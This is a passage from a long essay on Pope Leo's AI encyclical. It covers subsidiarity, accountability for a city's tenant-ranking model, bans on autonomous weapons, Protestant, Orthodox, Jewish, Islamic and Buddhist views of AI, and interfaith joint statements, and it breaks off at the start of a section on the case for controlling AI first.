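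The company also wants to keep the city's files, use them to improve the model, and sell the model to other cities. Applicants disclosed their debts and illnesses to get help with the rent, and under the universal destination of goods, the city should not let one firm make this information its private asset. The city could set up a common body with other cities to hold the records, license them for this purpose only, and let a university or a tenants' association test the model on them.

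Under subsidiarity, tenants, caseworkers and local charities need to help choose the criteria before the city signs the contract, and they need the power to change them later. A complaints desk would not be enough. If the charities had been consulted on the criteria, they would probably have mentioned the families sleeping on sofas.

Solidarity is a reason for the council to look for other people it would otherwise miss, such as the workers abroad who labelled the scanned letters and residents who never applied because the form was online. Justice requires the city to test for harm before the launch. It also bears on whether the city can leave the contract, because if the city has let its experienced caseworkers go, it would have to accept whatever the company does next. By the standard of integral human development, a risk score leaves out a good deal. A caseworker who visits a widower may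 find that he is behind with the rent because his wife always handled the bills, and that he needs company and help with a budget as much as money.

Leo says in paragraph 105 that responsibility must be clear at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. So the company must answer to the city for its data and its tests, and the council must answer to voters for the goal and the budget. The head of the housing office is responsible for how the staff use the ranking. The woman who comes 601st needs a named official who will read her file and give her reasons, and who can move her up the list if the ranking is wrong. If she gets only a score and a telephone number, the city has not met Leo's condition, even if the score is accurate.

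Subsidiarity and solidarity conflict if a neighbourhood panel asks to prioritise households that have lived in the city for ten years. Subsidiarity normally protects such local decisions, but this one would push recent immigrants down the list, and national equality law forbids it. Solidarity with the newcomers favours the law. A Catholic can defend the national rule without giving up subsidiarity, because the principle lets a higher body step in where a lower one cannot or will not protect people. But parliament then decides when the panel has failed, and a parliament that dislikes local variation will find failures too readily. National law could set minimum protections and leave the rest to the city, though people would still disagree about how much the minimum should cover.

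Privacy creates a further conflict. The model would probably need school and health records to find the families sleeping on sofas. Solidarity with those families is a reason to collect the records, but Leo also wants people to control their own data.

### One model for many places

A city could commission its own housing model, but not its own version of the large language models behind most current AI products. A company trains such a model once, at enormous cost, and people all over the world then use it. No town could decide what goes into it, so subsidiarity might seem not to apply.

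This is too quick, because training is only one of the decisions. Somebody must also choose which tasks to give the model, which local records it may consult, when a person has to step in, and whether to use it at all. A school district can make all these choices if its contract allows. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so a city with enough hardware can run and adapt its own copy. (Nobody can recall published weights, which is awkward for anyone who also wants tighter control over dangerous uses.)

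Local changes cannot easily repair gaps in a model's training. If a model was trained on very little Quechua, a school in the Peruvian Andes will not fix this by writing better instructions. For training itself, subsidiarity seems to support something weaker than local control, such as seats for affected communities on the bodies that set the standards.

ITIF thinks Leo has applied subsidiarity to the wrong target. It argues that the Church traditionally used the principle to limit the state, and that private arrangements generally fit it better than regulation does. ITIF is mostly right about the history. But Pius XI's reason for the principle was that it is unjust for a larger body to take over the work of smaller ones, and that applies whoever owns the larger body. In his 1931 encyclical he also attacked the despotic economic power of a few. ITIF misreads him when it claims that he praised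 a system in which firms enjoy "a certain monopoly privilege". Pius was describing the officially recognised associations of workers and employers in Fascist Italy, which had a monopoly on representing their members.

ITIF has a stronger point when it asks why Leo wants international rules. If a higher body should act only where lower ones cannot manage, somebody has to show that the lower ones cannot. Nobody has shown this for housing software, which a city and a national parliament can regulate together. The case for international rules is better where one country's restraint is useless unless its rivals do the same, or where a poor country has too little bargaining power to make a foreign company comply.

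### Answering for an opaque system

Leo's demand for clear responsibility is technically difficult to meet. A large model computes its answers from billions of numbers set during training, and even its developers often cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Tapia and Welikala worry that people excluded by such systems will have no identifiable person to confront and no reasons to contest. In the housing case, the official could blame the ranking, the office could blame the company, and the company could blame the data.

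But we can hold somebody responsible without being able to explain the machine. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a settled explanation of how they work, and hospitals still had to answer for patients who died during surgery. Similarly, a law could make the city liable to applicants for every wrongful refusal and leave it to recover its costs from the company.

Liability alone would not give the woman in 601st place the reasons for her ranking, and without them she can't tell whether to appeal. For records such as income, arrears and family size, a simple points system often predicts nearly as well as a complicated model, and an applicant can check the sum herself. If the opaque model still saves a few more homes, the city has to decide how many homes it is willing to lose to give applicants reasons they can check. People who accept all of Leo's principles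 could disagree about that.

Having a person approve each case helps less than one might hope. If two officials have 20 working days to review 2,400 of a model's rankings, each must get through 60 a day, or one every eight minutes in an eight-hour day. Most will learn to accept the model's ranking. The legal scholar Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, recalls Aquinas's view that people form virtues by repeated action, and infers that they lose them through disuse. If so, officials who let the model judge for some years may no longer be able to correct it.

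Defenders of the software reply that caseworkers are opaque too. A caseworker may turn down a family because he dislikes their accent, then write down a respectable reason. An auditor can check a model for this kind of bias by running the same file thousands of times with different surnames, which is impossible with a caseworker. This is a strong argument for auditing models, and perhaps for using them to check on caseworkers. But an applicant still needs an official who answers to her, because a model with good average results may still be wrong about her case.

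### Disarming AI

Leo's demand that we "disarm" AI covers much more than weapons. He wants to free AI from the mentality of "armed" competition, which he also finds in business and in the contest to shape what people think. Su interprets this as a call to give up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. In an arms race, each side does things it would rather not do because it fears that the other will do them first. For example, a company that wants six more months to test a model releases it now because a rival might take its customers. Leo says that regulating AI is not enough, perhaps because a company that thinks this way will try to get around every rule. He says that disarming AI does not mean renouncing technology, and at the launch he added that "we must build" as well, with broad participation in programming and regulating AI and in its benefits.

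Leo needs to reconcile his complaints about monopolies with his complaints about competition, since the usual cure for a monopoly is more competitors, and more competitors may mean a faster race. The two complaints are compatible if firms compete on some things and not on others. Airlines compete on fares, for example, but regulators do not let them compete by skipping maintenance. Such limits require enforceable common rules. A change of mentality won't be enough, because a company that disarms alone may lose its market to a less scrupulous one.

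In paragraph 106, Leo defends a slower pace where institutions have not kept up, writing that a call for "a slower pace in adopting AI" does not mean opposing progress. *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (Wysocki, 2026) connects such remarks with the debate about pausing AI development, but the quoted phrase concerns adoption. A city could wait a year before using a model to rank tenants, for example, without asking anyone to stop training models.

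But if the housing model really would save 90 homes a year, six months of consultation would mean about 45 fewer homes saved. Consultation can also give power to the wrong people. In American towns, the residents who speak at planning meetings are disproportionately homeowners, and most of them oppose new housing. A public meeting about the housing model might well attract the people who least need it, and a company's competitors or a threatened department could prolong the consultation for years.

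These are good reasons to consult differently. The city could draw a panel by lot from tenants and past applicants, pay them for their time, ask them a limited question about the criteria, and set a deadline of eight weeks. It could also start with a small trial, since Leo wants communities to be able to make corrections as well as choices. He asks that they have a say, which need not be a veto. By the company's figures, an eight-week delay would still lose about 14 homes, but the panel might save more than that if it noticed the families sleeping on sofas.

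Leo's own encyclical is an awkward model of participation. Jacobin complains that he did not continue the broad consultation that Francis introduced. Leo says that he listened deeply to engineers, officials, parents and teachers, but he asks companies to do more than listen. The Church may also seem badly placed to lecture anyone on oversight, because it concealed sexual abuse for decades. *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026) concedes that this doubt is fair, but replies that Leo understands the failures and even thanks journalists for helping the Church to reform. In the encyclical he also asks pardon, in the Church's name, for its slowness to condemn slavery. None of this settles whether his argument about technical power is true, but if anything, the Church's record supports his view that people with power need outside checks.

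### Lethal and irreversible decisions

Leo would keep some decisions away from machines no matter how well institutions work. In the fifth chapter, he says that nobody may leave lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to an AI system. He wants armed forces to be able to trace how each decision was made, and he calls for an international framework. He is mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

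On 30 October, before governments met in Geneva to discuss such weapons, he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). In November the Holy See gave the conference a paper asking for a moratorium, a binding treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets (InfoVaticana, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). The Rome Declaration of July, which the Vatican promoted, would also keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons (InfoVaticana, *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional*, 2026).

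The usual argument for the ban is about responsibility. If a drone kills a farmer because it mistook his rake for a rifle, the programmer never saw him and the commander never chose him. But a law could make the commander answer for every death the drone causes, just as it could make the city answer for every refusal. So Leo needs a further argument. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his remark that "machines are tools, not persons", which suggests one. On this view, only someone who can grasp what a human life is may decide to end one, and a tool cannot grasp that. A person can accept the ban without being Catholic. António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in August that the autonomous targeting of humans would cross "a moral red line".

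A critic will say that a machine feels no fear or desire for revenge, and can wait until someone shoots at it. If autonomous weapons killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, the ban would lead to five more civilian deaths. This is the asylum argument with higher stakes. A partial answer is that the comparison should cover whole wars, not single battles. Guterres and Spoljaric warn that such weapons make it easier to wage war, and a software fault would affect every drone that runs the same software. If autonomous weapons still saved lives once these effects were counted, Leo's case would depend entirely on the claim about what a tool can grasp, and people who judge by results would not accept it.

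Speed is another difficulty, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A ban limited to weapons that choose people as targets would still allow a gun that shoots down missiles, but a system that also fires at aircraft will sometimes target a pilot.

Outside war, it is hard to say which decisions count as irreversible. Deporting someone to a country where she will be killed plainly counts. The city's refusal of rent aid can be reversed on appeal, but a family that loses its home in January will not get it back by winning in June. Under Leo's rule, the city would have to identify the refusals that could leave a family without its home and have an official decide each one, with much more than eight minutes to do so.

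## Protestant, Orthodox, Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist views

Pope Leo's encyclical tells Catholics what the Church thinks about AI. Most other believers have no equivalent, because nobody in their tradition has the authority to write one. Baptists vote, rabbis answer questions case by case, and Muslim jurists and Buddhist teachers debate without a final authority to settle their disagreements. No writer on AI speaks for a whole religion. How a tradition settles its own disputes also affects its view of who should settle disputes about AI.

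### Evangelicals, the Bible and the AI race

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, is an association of self-governing churches that send delegates, called messengers, to vote on resolutions each year. In 2023 the messengers asked for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. A former head of the convention's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such a resolution binds nobody's conscience but is a serious sign of what Southern Baptists think at the time.

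In 2019 the commission had already released a statement of principles with twelve articles of affirmations and denials. Christianity Today (2019) reported that the signers deny that people should ever use technology to "usurp or subvert" human dominion over creation. They also reject using AI for sexual pleasure and collecting data in ways that manipulate or coerce people.

In June 2026 Southern Baptist leaders addressed their own use of AI in Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). They agree with Leo that technology is not morally neutral, and they warn that its ends will not always match those of ministry, which they take to be virtue and wisdom. Suppose a pastor has a chatbot write his sermon, and the congregation likes it better than his usual ones. The software has worked, but a week spent studying the passage ought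 to change the preacher as well as produce a sermon, and he has skipped that study. Many pastors will face this choice soon, since 10 percent of US Protestant pastors already use AI regularly and another 32 percent are experimenting with it, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026).

Catholic social teaching appeals to reason as well as revelation, so Leo can expect an atheist to follow much of his argument. The Brentwood drafters argue from the Bible, which they hold to be without error and sufficient for ministry. This gives ordinary Baptists a way to challenge their leaders, because they all have the same Bible. But the Bible doesn't mention training data, and deriving a rule about chatbots from the belief that humans are made in God's image takes the same kind of fallible judgement that Catholics argue about.

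Protestants in the Reformed tradition, which goes back to John Calvin, have a fuller account of authority. In 1880 the Dutch theologian and politician Abraham Kuyper argued that family, church, school, business and state each receive their authority directly from God, and that none may run another's affairs. This view resembles subsidiarity but is less hierarchical. Under subsidiarity, parliament lets a school choose its tutoring software because the school can manage the choice, and steps in if it cannot. For Kuyper, teaching is the school's own calling. The state may protect a pupil whom the school mistreats, or stop a software company from dictating the curriculum, but it may not take over the teaching on the ground that it would teach better.

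On 21 May 2025 two American evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter about AI, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They told him that he is the world's leader "by Divine Providence to also guide AI", and wrote of the AI race that "There is no alternative. We must win." They want AI that cures diseases, and they oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked for an advisory council that would include people of faith and ethicists without a commercial motive.

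Leo wants to free AI from this kind of competition. Moore and Rodriguez could answer that a country that disarms alone will lose, but racing also makes the uncontrolled machine they fear more likely. Their position is consistent if winning means being first with useful medicines, but if it means being first with the most powerful system, they are asking Trump to speed up even though doing so tends to produce the machine they want him to avoid.

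The appeal to providence is also weak. Paul wrote to the Romans that God has instituted the existing authorities, but that would include the government in Beijing, so the verse cannot show that an American president has a special right to guide AI for everyone. The ministers were also wrong that "virtually all religious traditions" warn against a world where work is unnecessary. In Genesis, toil is a punishment, and Theravada Buddhist monks live on alms and follow a rule that forbids them to dig the soil.

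Perrigo points out in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the letter departs from Trump's own policy, since his advisers have tended to dismiss the danger of losing control of AI. The National Association of Evangelicals asked Congress in 2025 not to bar states from regulating AI, and 43 faith leaders made a similar request that November, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*. A Catholic might call this subsidiarity; the association's plainer reason is that both federal and state governments have a part in protecting citizens from harm.

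### The World Council of Churches and the Orthodox

The World Council of Churches has 356 Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other member churches, with more than 580 million Christians in total, according to its *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026). It cannot give these churches orders, and its statements have to be acceptable to both Swedish Lutherans and Romanian Orthodox. In 2023 its central committee expressed concern about "the absence of effective regulation" of a technology that could do great harm as well as good, Orthodox Times reported. The committee asked member churches to press their governments for rules and to study what AI means for human self-understanding, according to the World Council of Churches.

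Individual leaders can be more direct. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, told the council's panel in February 2026 that technology that helps the blind to see and the lame to walk can be a mark of the messianic age. She said theologians should welcome it in principle but also ask who benefits in the short run and who in the long run. According to the World Council of Churches (2026), Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the German Lutheran bishop who moderates the council's central committee, complained in June that data corporations "have taken on the character of monopolies". He had welcomed Leo's encyclical when it came out, as the NCCA, Australia's national council of churches, reported.

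Other members put inequality between countries first. *Faith leaders call for "spiritual revolution" to counter AI-driven global inequality* (World Council of Churches, 2025) reports that 45 church leaders, theologians and academics met in South Korea that year and called for a "spiritual revolution" against technology's part in deepening this inequality. Also in 2025, Park Seong-Won told a world assembly of Reformed churches that AI and the climate emergency are the two great challenges to life on the planet (Park, 2025, in *Justice at Heart of Our Faith*).

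The council has gone further than the Vatican on war. In June 2026 it signed a statement asking states and companies to halt the use of AI throughout military "kill chains", including systems that only suggest targets or support decisions (World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026)). Leo's demand for human oversight, by contrast, may be satisfied if a program proposes a house to bomb and an officer studies the evidence before approving the strike. The council's stricter rule makes sense if officers under pressure approve nearly everything the software proposes, but it would also rule out a program that warns an officer that there is a school next to the target.

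The Orthodox churches share one faith, but each governs itself through a synod of bishops. The Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople ranks first in honour but cannot command the others. The Russian church issued a social teaching in 2000, and theologians working for the Ecumenical Patriarchate published another in 2020 that is much more favourable to democracy and human rights. An Orthodox teaching becomes settled when the churches accept it over time, a slow process compared with AI, which changes every few months.

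Elizabeta Kitanovich, who teaches theology at an Orthodox institute in Brussels, believes that we can understand a person only in relation to God and other people, according to *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson 2026), a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum. She sees freedom as the capacity to move towards the good in communion with God and others, so more options do not by themselves make anyone freer. She concludes that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for decisions that affect human life, because it lacks this freedom and cannot repent.

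Repentance is an unusual requirement for a decision-maker, but it fits the asylum case well. An officer who wrongly sent a woman back to danger can recognize what he did, feel ashamed, and become more careful. If the ministry's software makes the same mistake, engineers can retrain it, but nobody has then admitted fault. A lawyer will object that courts hold companies liable even though companies do not repent either. Kitanovich's argument therefore better supports keeping a person responsible for each decision than keeping software out of the process.

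Most of this is close to the Vatican's account of human intelligence as embodied and relational. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Kitanovich puts inner transformation and compassion ahead of outward efficiency, while Leo gives much more space to laws, data and firms. A government can act on Leo's demand for clear responsibility, but it cannot legislate inner transformation.

### Jewish law and recorded disagreement

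Rabbis usually approach a new technology by comparing it with cases that earlier rabbis decided. A self-driving car whose brakes fail, for example, may have to either go straight and kill five people or swerve and kill one. Under an ancient ruling, travellers must not hand over one of their group to attackers, even if the attackers will otherwise kill them all. In the twentieth century Avraham Karelitz, a rabbi known as the Hazon Ish, considered whether a bystander may deflect an arrow flying towards a crowd if it would then kill one person elsewhere. He thought this case might be different, because deflecting an arrow is an act of rescue and handing someone over is an act of cruelty, but he left the question open. Eliezer Waldenberg, another leading authority, rejected the distinction. Mois Navon, a rabbi who was one of the first engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, has applied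 this debate to programming self-driving cars.

Catholic moral theologians also argue from cases and distinguish intending a death from foreseeing one. Catholic and Jewish ethics differ more deeply in how they handle disagreement among experts. In the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer argues with his colleagues about the purity of an oven. He calls on miracles to prove his point, and finally a voice from heaven declares him right. Rabbi Joshua replies, quoting Deuteronomy, that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority rules against Eliezer.

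Leo holds that technical power does not entitle anyone to govern. The rabbis in the story go further and hold that even being right does not entitle someone to overrule the people whose job it is to decide. If an AI system one day gave better moral advice than any human, a community that followed Rabbi Joshua would hear the advice, argue about it and vote. However, the majority then banish Eliezer, and the Talmud describes the suffering that follows.

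Jewish law also preserves minority opinions. The Mishnah, the law code at the core of the Talmud, says it records them because a later court may want to rely on one. The law committee of Conservative Judaism still works somewhat like this. A paper that receives six of the committee's 25 votes becomes a valid position for the movement's rabbis, so the committee can approve contradictory rulings, as it did on gay relationships in 2006.

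This makes one of the G20 draft's proposals awkward for Jews. Richardson recommends tests that would require AI models to answer questions about a religion from the consensus of its followers, and then invite users to explore other perspectives. A model that gave only the consensus on the arrow would get Jewish law wrong, because a student needs to learn the disagreement too. The proposal would work better if the tests also rewarded models for reporting who dissented and why.

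Somebody still has to choose which way the car turns, even after the disagreement has been recorded. But a manufacturer could publish the rule it chose along with the best argument against it, so that a regulator who later wanted to reverse the choice would have an argument to start from.

The golem, an artificial man made of clay or dust, is the closest thing Jewish tradition has to a precedent for AI. In the Talmud, Rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men required for communal prayer. He said it could not, and reasoned that Zeira had not committed murder by destroying the creature, because no woman had given birth to it.

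These texts suggest two tests of humanity, speech and birth. For centuries the two tests gave the same result, because golems were silent. A chatbot can speak but was not born, so a rabbi applying the precedent now has to decide which test was the important one. Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden passed on a legend in which the golem keeps growing until its maker, afraid that it will destroy the world, tears away the divine name that gives it life, and the golem scratches his face. The legal discussion is more useful here than the common reading of the golem as a warning about losing control, because it concerns what we would owe such a creature and what it could do on our behalf.

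Navon argues that making conscious robots to serve us would be making slaves, so we should not make them. In *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), he considers robots that only seem human and draws on the laws about servants. The medieval philosopher Maimonides allowed a master to work a non-Jewish slave hard, but said a pious and wise person would show mercy. Navon infers that people should treat humanlike robots decently for the sake of their own character. The source is uncomfortable because a slave had a claim to decent treatment that did not depend on the master's character, though if the robot has no mind, only the owner's character is at stake.

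David Zvi Kalman, who studies Jewish thought and technology at Harvard, expects the most distinctive Jewish contributions to AI policy to come from communal practice rather than abstract theology. His example in Richardson's draft is the Sabbath, which Jews have adapted to new devices while keeping the day's purpose. A family that switches off its phones for a day makes a judgment about ends, because it treats some hours as too valuable to use efficiently, and it finds this much easier because the neighbours do the same.

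Communities can use such habits to bargain. In the mid-2000s a committee of ultra-Orthodox rabbis in Israel got mobile phone companies to sell handsets without internet access to hundreds of thousands of customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. A community that can refuse to buy is one answer to Jacobin's complaint that Leo does not say who could stand up to the technology companies. But critics have accused the committee of blocking helpline numbers too, so members of a tight community may escape the company's control and end up more firmly under the rabbis' control.

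### Islamic law and the public interest

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a steward or successor, on the earth, and they ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. Muslim writers on technology often begin from this idea of stewardship, or *khilafa*, in which human beings hold the earth in trust, will answer to God for what they do with it, and are capable of misusing it. The idea is close to the universal destination of goods, since in both, ownership is not absolute.

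Most Muslims recognise no office like the pope's. Sunni jurists may issue contrary *fatwas*, or legal opinions, and Shia Muslims usually follow a senior living scholar of their choice. A jurist's authority rests on learning and on knowing the questioner's circumstances, so the journalist Mayssoun Olabi warns against asking AI for religious rulings. According to Richardson, Olabi thinks that whether we may use AI depends on how we use it, but that a model lacks lived context and deep scholarship and cannot reliably tell truth from error.

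When no text settles a question, Muslim jurists look to the *maqasid*, the higher aims of the law, and to *maslaha*, the public interest. The eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali listed five aims: to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Later jurists ranked interests under each aim as necessities, needs or refinements. According to the Holy See Press Office, the jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah described AI in these terms at the 2024 Hiroshima signing of the Rome Call, as a mixture of interests, harms and benefits.

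Suppose a health ministry holds 200,000 old chest X-rays. A foreign company offers to use them to train a model that would detect tuberculosis in 500 people a year whom radiologists miss. In return, it wants to keep the scans, with the patients' names, and use them for other products, though the patients never agreed to any of this.

The Qur'an forbids believers to spy on one another, and jurists treat a patient's secrets as a trust, though no text mentions X-rays. The next step is to identify the aims involved. Finding tuberculosis protects life and counts as a necessity. Privacy falls under honour, which some jurists add to the list as a sixth aim. The company's other products are at most a convenience.

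Without a supporting text, al-Ghazali would let public interest override an ordinary rule only if the benefit is necessary, certain and general. The names are not necessary, because a model can learn to read lungs without them, so the jurist need not weigh them against lives. To make sure the benefit is certain, the ministry should test the model on its own patients before relying on the figure of 500. To make sure it is general, the ministry should see that villages without an X-ray machine benefit too. The jurist might then advise the ministry to remove the names, keep the scans, and license them for tuberculosis only.

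If the company refuses those terms and nobody else will build the model, the method no longer leads to a single answer. One jurist will say that 500 people a year matter more than the secrecy of old scans, and another that a trust does not lapse because breaking it would be useful. The legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub finds both views in the tradition. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), he argues that Muslims have understood *maslaha* both as welfare, which can be added up, and as duty, which may forbid such calculations. He keeps both understandings and proposes that international standards for AI be pluralist, drawing on Islamic and other traditions alongside the Western theories that now dominate.

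The ministry may fairly object that it cannot sign half a contract, and pluralism about standards does not remove the need for someone to decide. But by then the method has already ruled out handing over the names and shown exactly which question remains.

Amana Raquib and colleagues, in *Islamic Virtue-Based Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), object that most AI ethics takes the goals of AI for granted. They examine the economic system in which companies deploy AI and ask what sort of people and society it produces, drawing on the higher aims of Islamic law and on virtues such as justice. In the tuberculosis case, they would ask why a ministry must trade its patients' records for a public good, and whether doctors who get used to such trades will still see a record as something entrusted to them. Their objection is very close to Leo's complaint about the technocratic paradigm.

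This answer differs from the Catholic one in two ways. First, protecting religion is one of the law's aims, and a non-Muslim citizen may reasonably ask what that would mean for an AI model that answers questions about faith. Some modern scholars interpret this aim as freedom of belief, which would bring it close to what the Catholic Church has taught since the Second Vatican Council. Second, Richardson reports that Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar at Cambridge, argues that individuals and whole communities must keep the right to refuse AI. Leo asks that communities have a say in how others build and use AI, which is less than a right to refuse it. Chaudhary's right is harder to respect when a town declines the tuberculosis model, and some of its children would have voted to accept it, than when a town declines a chatbot.

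### Buddhism and the trouble with preferences

Buddhism has no creator in whose image people might be made, and most Buddhists deny that people have souls. Buddhist ethics begins from suffering, which the Buddha traced to craving and ignorance. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok who wrote *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), judges an AI system by whether it helps to reduce suffering, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it. A police force that wants to use facial recognition, for example, would have to show that the system does no harm. He also holds that technical excellence cannot be separated from ethical excellence, so he considers a very capable system that increases suffering to be badly engineered.

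Buddhist concern extends to every being that can suffer. Suppose a poultry company uses AI to fit more hens into a shed and keep them just healthy enough to lay. A Buddhist can object directly on behalf of the hens. A Catholic can also object, but on the basis of the Church's teaching that making animals suffer needlessly is contrary to human dignity.

The most far-reaching Buddhist argument concerns preferences. Developers often ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, fit a model that scores answers by how likely people are to pick them, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This treats people's preferences as the goal. Engineers try to correct for the bad choices people make when they are tired or misinformed, but the standard usually remains what the person would want under better conditions.

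Peter Hershock, an American philosopher in Hawaii, doubts that technology should be judged by how well it gives people what they want. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he argues that to get better at getting what we want, we must get better at wanting, which requires never being quite satisfied with what we get. For example, a man might watch a short video because he is restless. The service learns from this and offers a better one. After a year, it predicts his choices almost perfectly, and he is more restless than when he began. Each recommendation gave him what he preferred, but a Buddhist would say that the service has trained him in craving.

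The Buddhist doctrine of no-self raises a further problem for aligning AI with people's preferences. In an old dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks King Milinda whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame. It is none of these, since "chariot" is only a convenient name for the parts working together. Nagasena says the same of a person, who is a stream of feelings, perceptions and habits, each arising from earlier conditions. If so, the preferences have no fixed owner for an AI system to consult. What a user wants this evening depends partly on what the system showed him last night, so a system aligned with his wants is partly aligned with its own past output.

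A defender of preferences can accept most of this. If the man would like to be less restless, he has a preference about his preferences, and a better system would serve that one. This is a good reply, and many Buddhists would recognise in his wish the healthy desire that starts people on the path. But it fails for someone who has no such wish and is content to go on watching. To help him, the system would have to override what he wants for the sake of his liberation, and it is hard to imagine anyone we would trust to run such a system. Buddhists have their own reason for caution, since according to the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of the Buddha's sayings, no one can purify another. The argument therefore gives a company good reason to stop encouraging craving, but does not justify trying to cure people of it.

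Leo similarly criticizes platforms that exploit people's weaknesses, but he defends a self whose inner freedom these platforms undermine. The two sides also reject the transhumanist hope of living indefinitely, for nearly opposite reasons. Father Baggot thinks transhumanists are settling for less than eternal life with God. A Buddhist would more likely see their hope as a craving for continued existence, one of the cravings the Buddha said cause suffering.

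Hershock thinks "the alignment problem" is a misleading name, because a problem can be solved once people agree on what they want, while people whose values conflict face what he calls a predicament. A powerful AI system built to serve those values will magnify the conflict. He wants many ethical traditions to work through such conflicts together, with none in charge.

According to Richardson's draft, some Buddhists, often under Western influence, fear that AI will amplify greed and ignorance, while others in Asia welcome robot monks. The draft also describes a proposal by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, for AI systems modelled on *kami*, the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or village. Each system would serve one community and be accountable to it, instead of one central intelligence serving everyone. Tang's proposal is closer to subsidiarity than anything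 Leo suggests for training large models, though each community would still need someone to fund its computers.

### What the joint statements agree on

Besides the Rome Call, leaders of different faiths have signed several texts about AI since 2025. They agree most firmly that humans must stay in control. Christian and Jewish leaders who met in Rome on 23 October 2025 declared that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public" (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). *Fraternity in the age of AI*, in which experts and scholars of several faiths appeal to Leo and other leaders, sets nearly the same conditions.

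The signers of the appeal also want to keep life-and-death decisions away from AI in war, health care, courts and border control, a limit that would probably cover the ministry's asylum software. Like Richardson's draft, they oppose legal personhood for AI because such status could let companies escape liability. In April 2026 twenty religious leaders told Congress that a decision to take life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). They complained that the Pentagon's rule on human judgement is vague and that the defence secretary can change it at any time.

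The similar wording used by people with such different beliefs is weaker evidence of a common religious judgement than it looks, because some of them had help from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. The institute gave journalists the evangelical letter to Trump, and the head of its religion programme is a lead writer of Richardson's draft. It also pays for AI courses for pastors and imams, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. It backs *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and several labour unions. None of this makes the signers insincere, and the institute may have gone to religious leaders because they already agreed with it.

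*The Port Louis Resolution* (2026) came from a different network, Religions for Peace, and has different priorities. Its international council, which includes Muslim, Orthodox, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist leaders, met in Mauritius in June 2026. The council's members worry about public debate and AI's use of electricity and water, and they ask regulators for strict guidelines that draw on *Magnifica Humanitas*. The resolution does not mention superintelligence. Speakers at the same meeting asked for an ethical framework that would be both "a brake" and "a compass", according to Religions for Peace's *Action Over Rhetoric* (2026).

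The joint texts focus much more on restraining AI. The Rome signers say that AI must serve human dignity and the common good, but they do not say what to do when the two conflict, or when something that benefits one group takes away another's jobs. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "religious communities see priorities differently", which helps explain the omission. Not every tradition could sign every text, either, because some rest on beliefs that others do not share. The Rome statement starts from the belief that people are created in the image of God, which a Buddhist would have to reject.

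They also disagree about the race between countries. The *Fraternity* appeal calls for avoiding an irresponsible race towards ever more powerful AI. Moore told Trump that America must win the race, then signed the Rome statement five months later. These positions are compatible only if the race stops short of superintelligence, and neither text specifies who would stop it. The *Fraternity* appeal comes closest, calling for a binding treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers. Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of Religions for Peace, admits that its members "have not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action" (Religions for Peace's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026)).

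The condition about public consent leaves out the more basic question of whether what the public wants is good. If engineers made superintelligence safe, and 70 percent of people in every country voted to build it so that nobody need grow old or work again, the Rome signers' conditions would be met. But Leo would still ask whether people had become more humane, Hershock would say the vote expressed a great deal of craving, and Kitanovich would doubt that anyone had become freer. Their traditions judge the public's wishes, though in the joint statements they have agreed to count those wishes as one of the tests.

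## The reply that preventing loss of control comes first

Many alignment researchers would say that anyone arguing about what AI is for, or about who may decide, assumes that people can make an AI system do what they decide. If a system becomes much more capable than its makers and they cannot control it, it will not serve their ends, the pope's, or anyone else's. On this view, the most urgent job is to make such systems controllable, and people can argue about purposes afterwards.

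### The case for control

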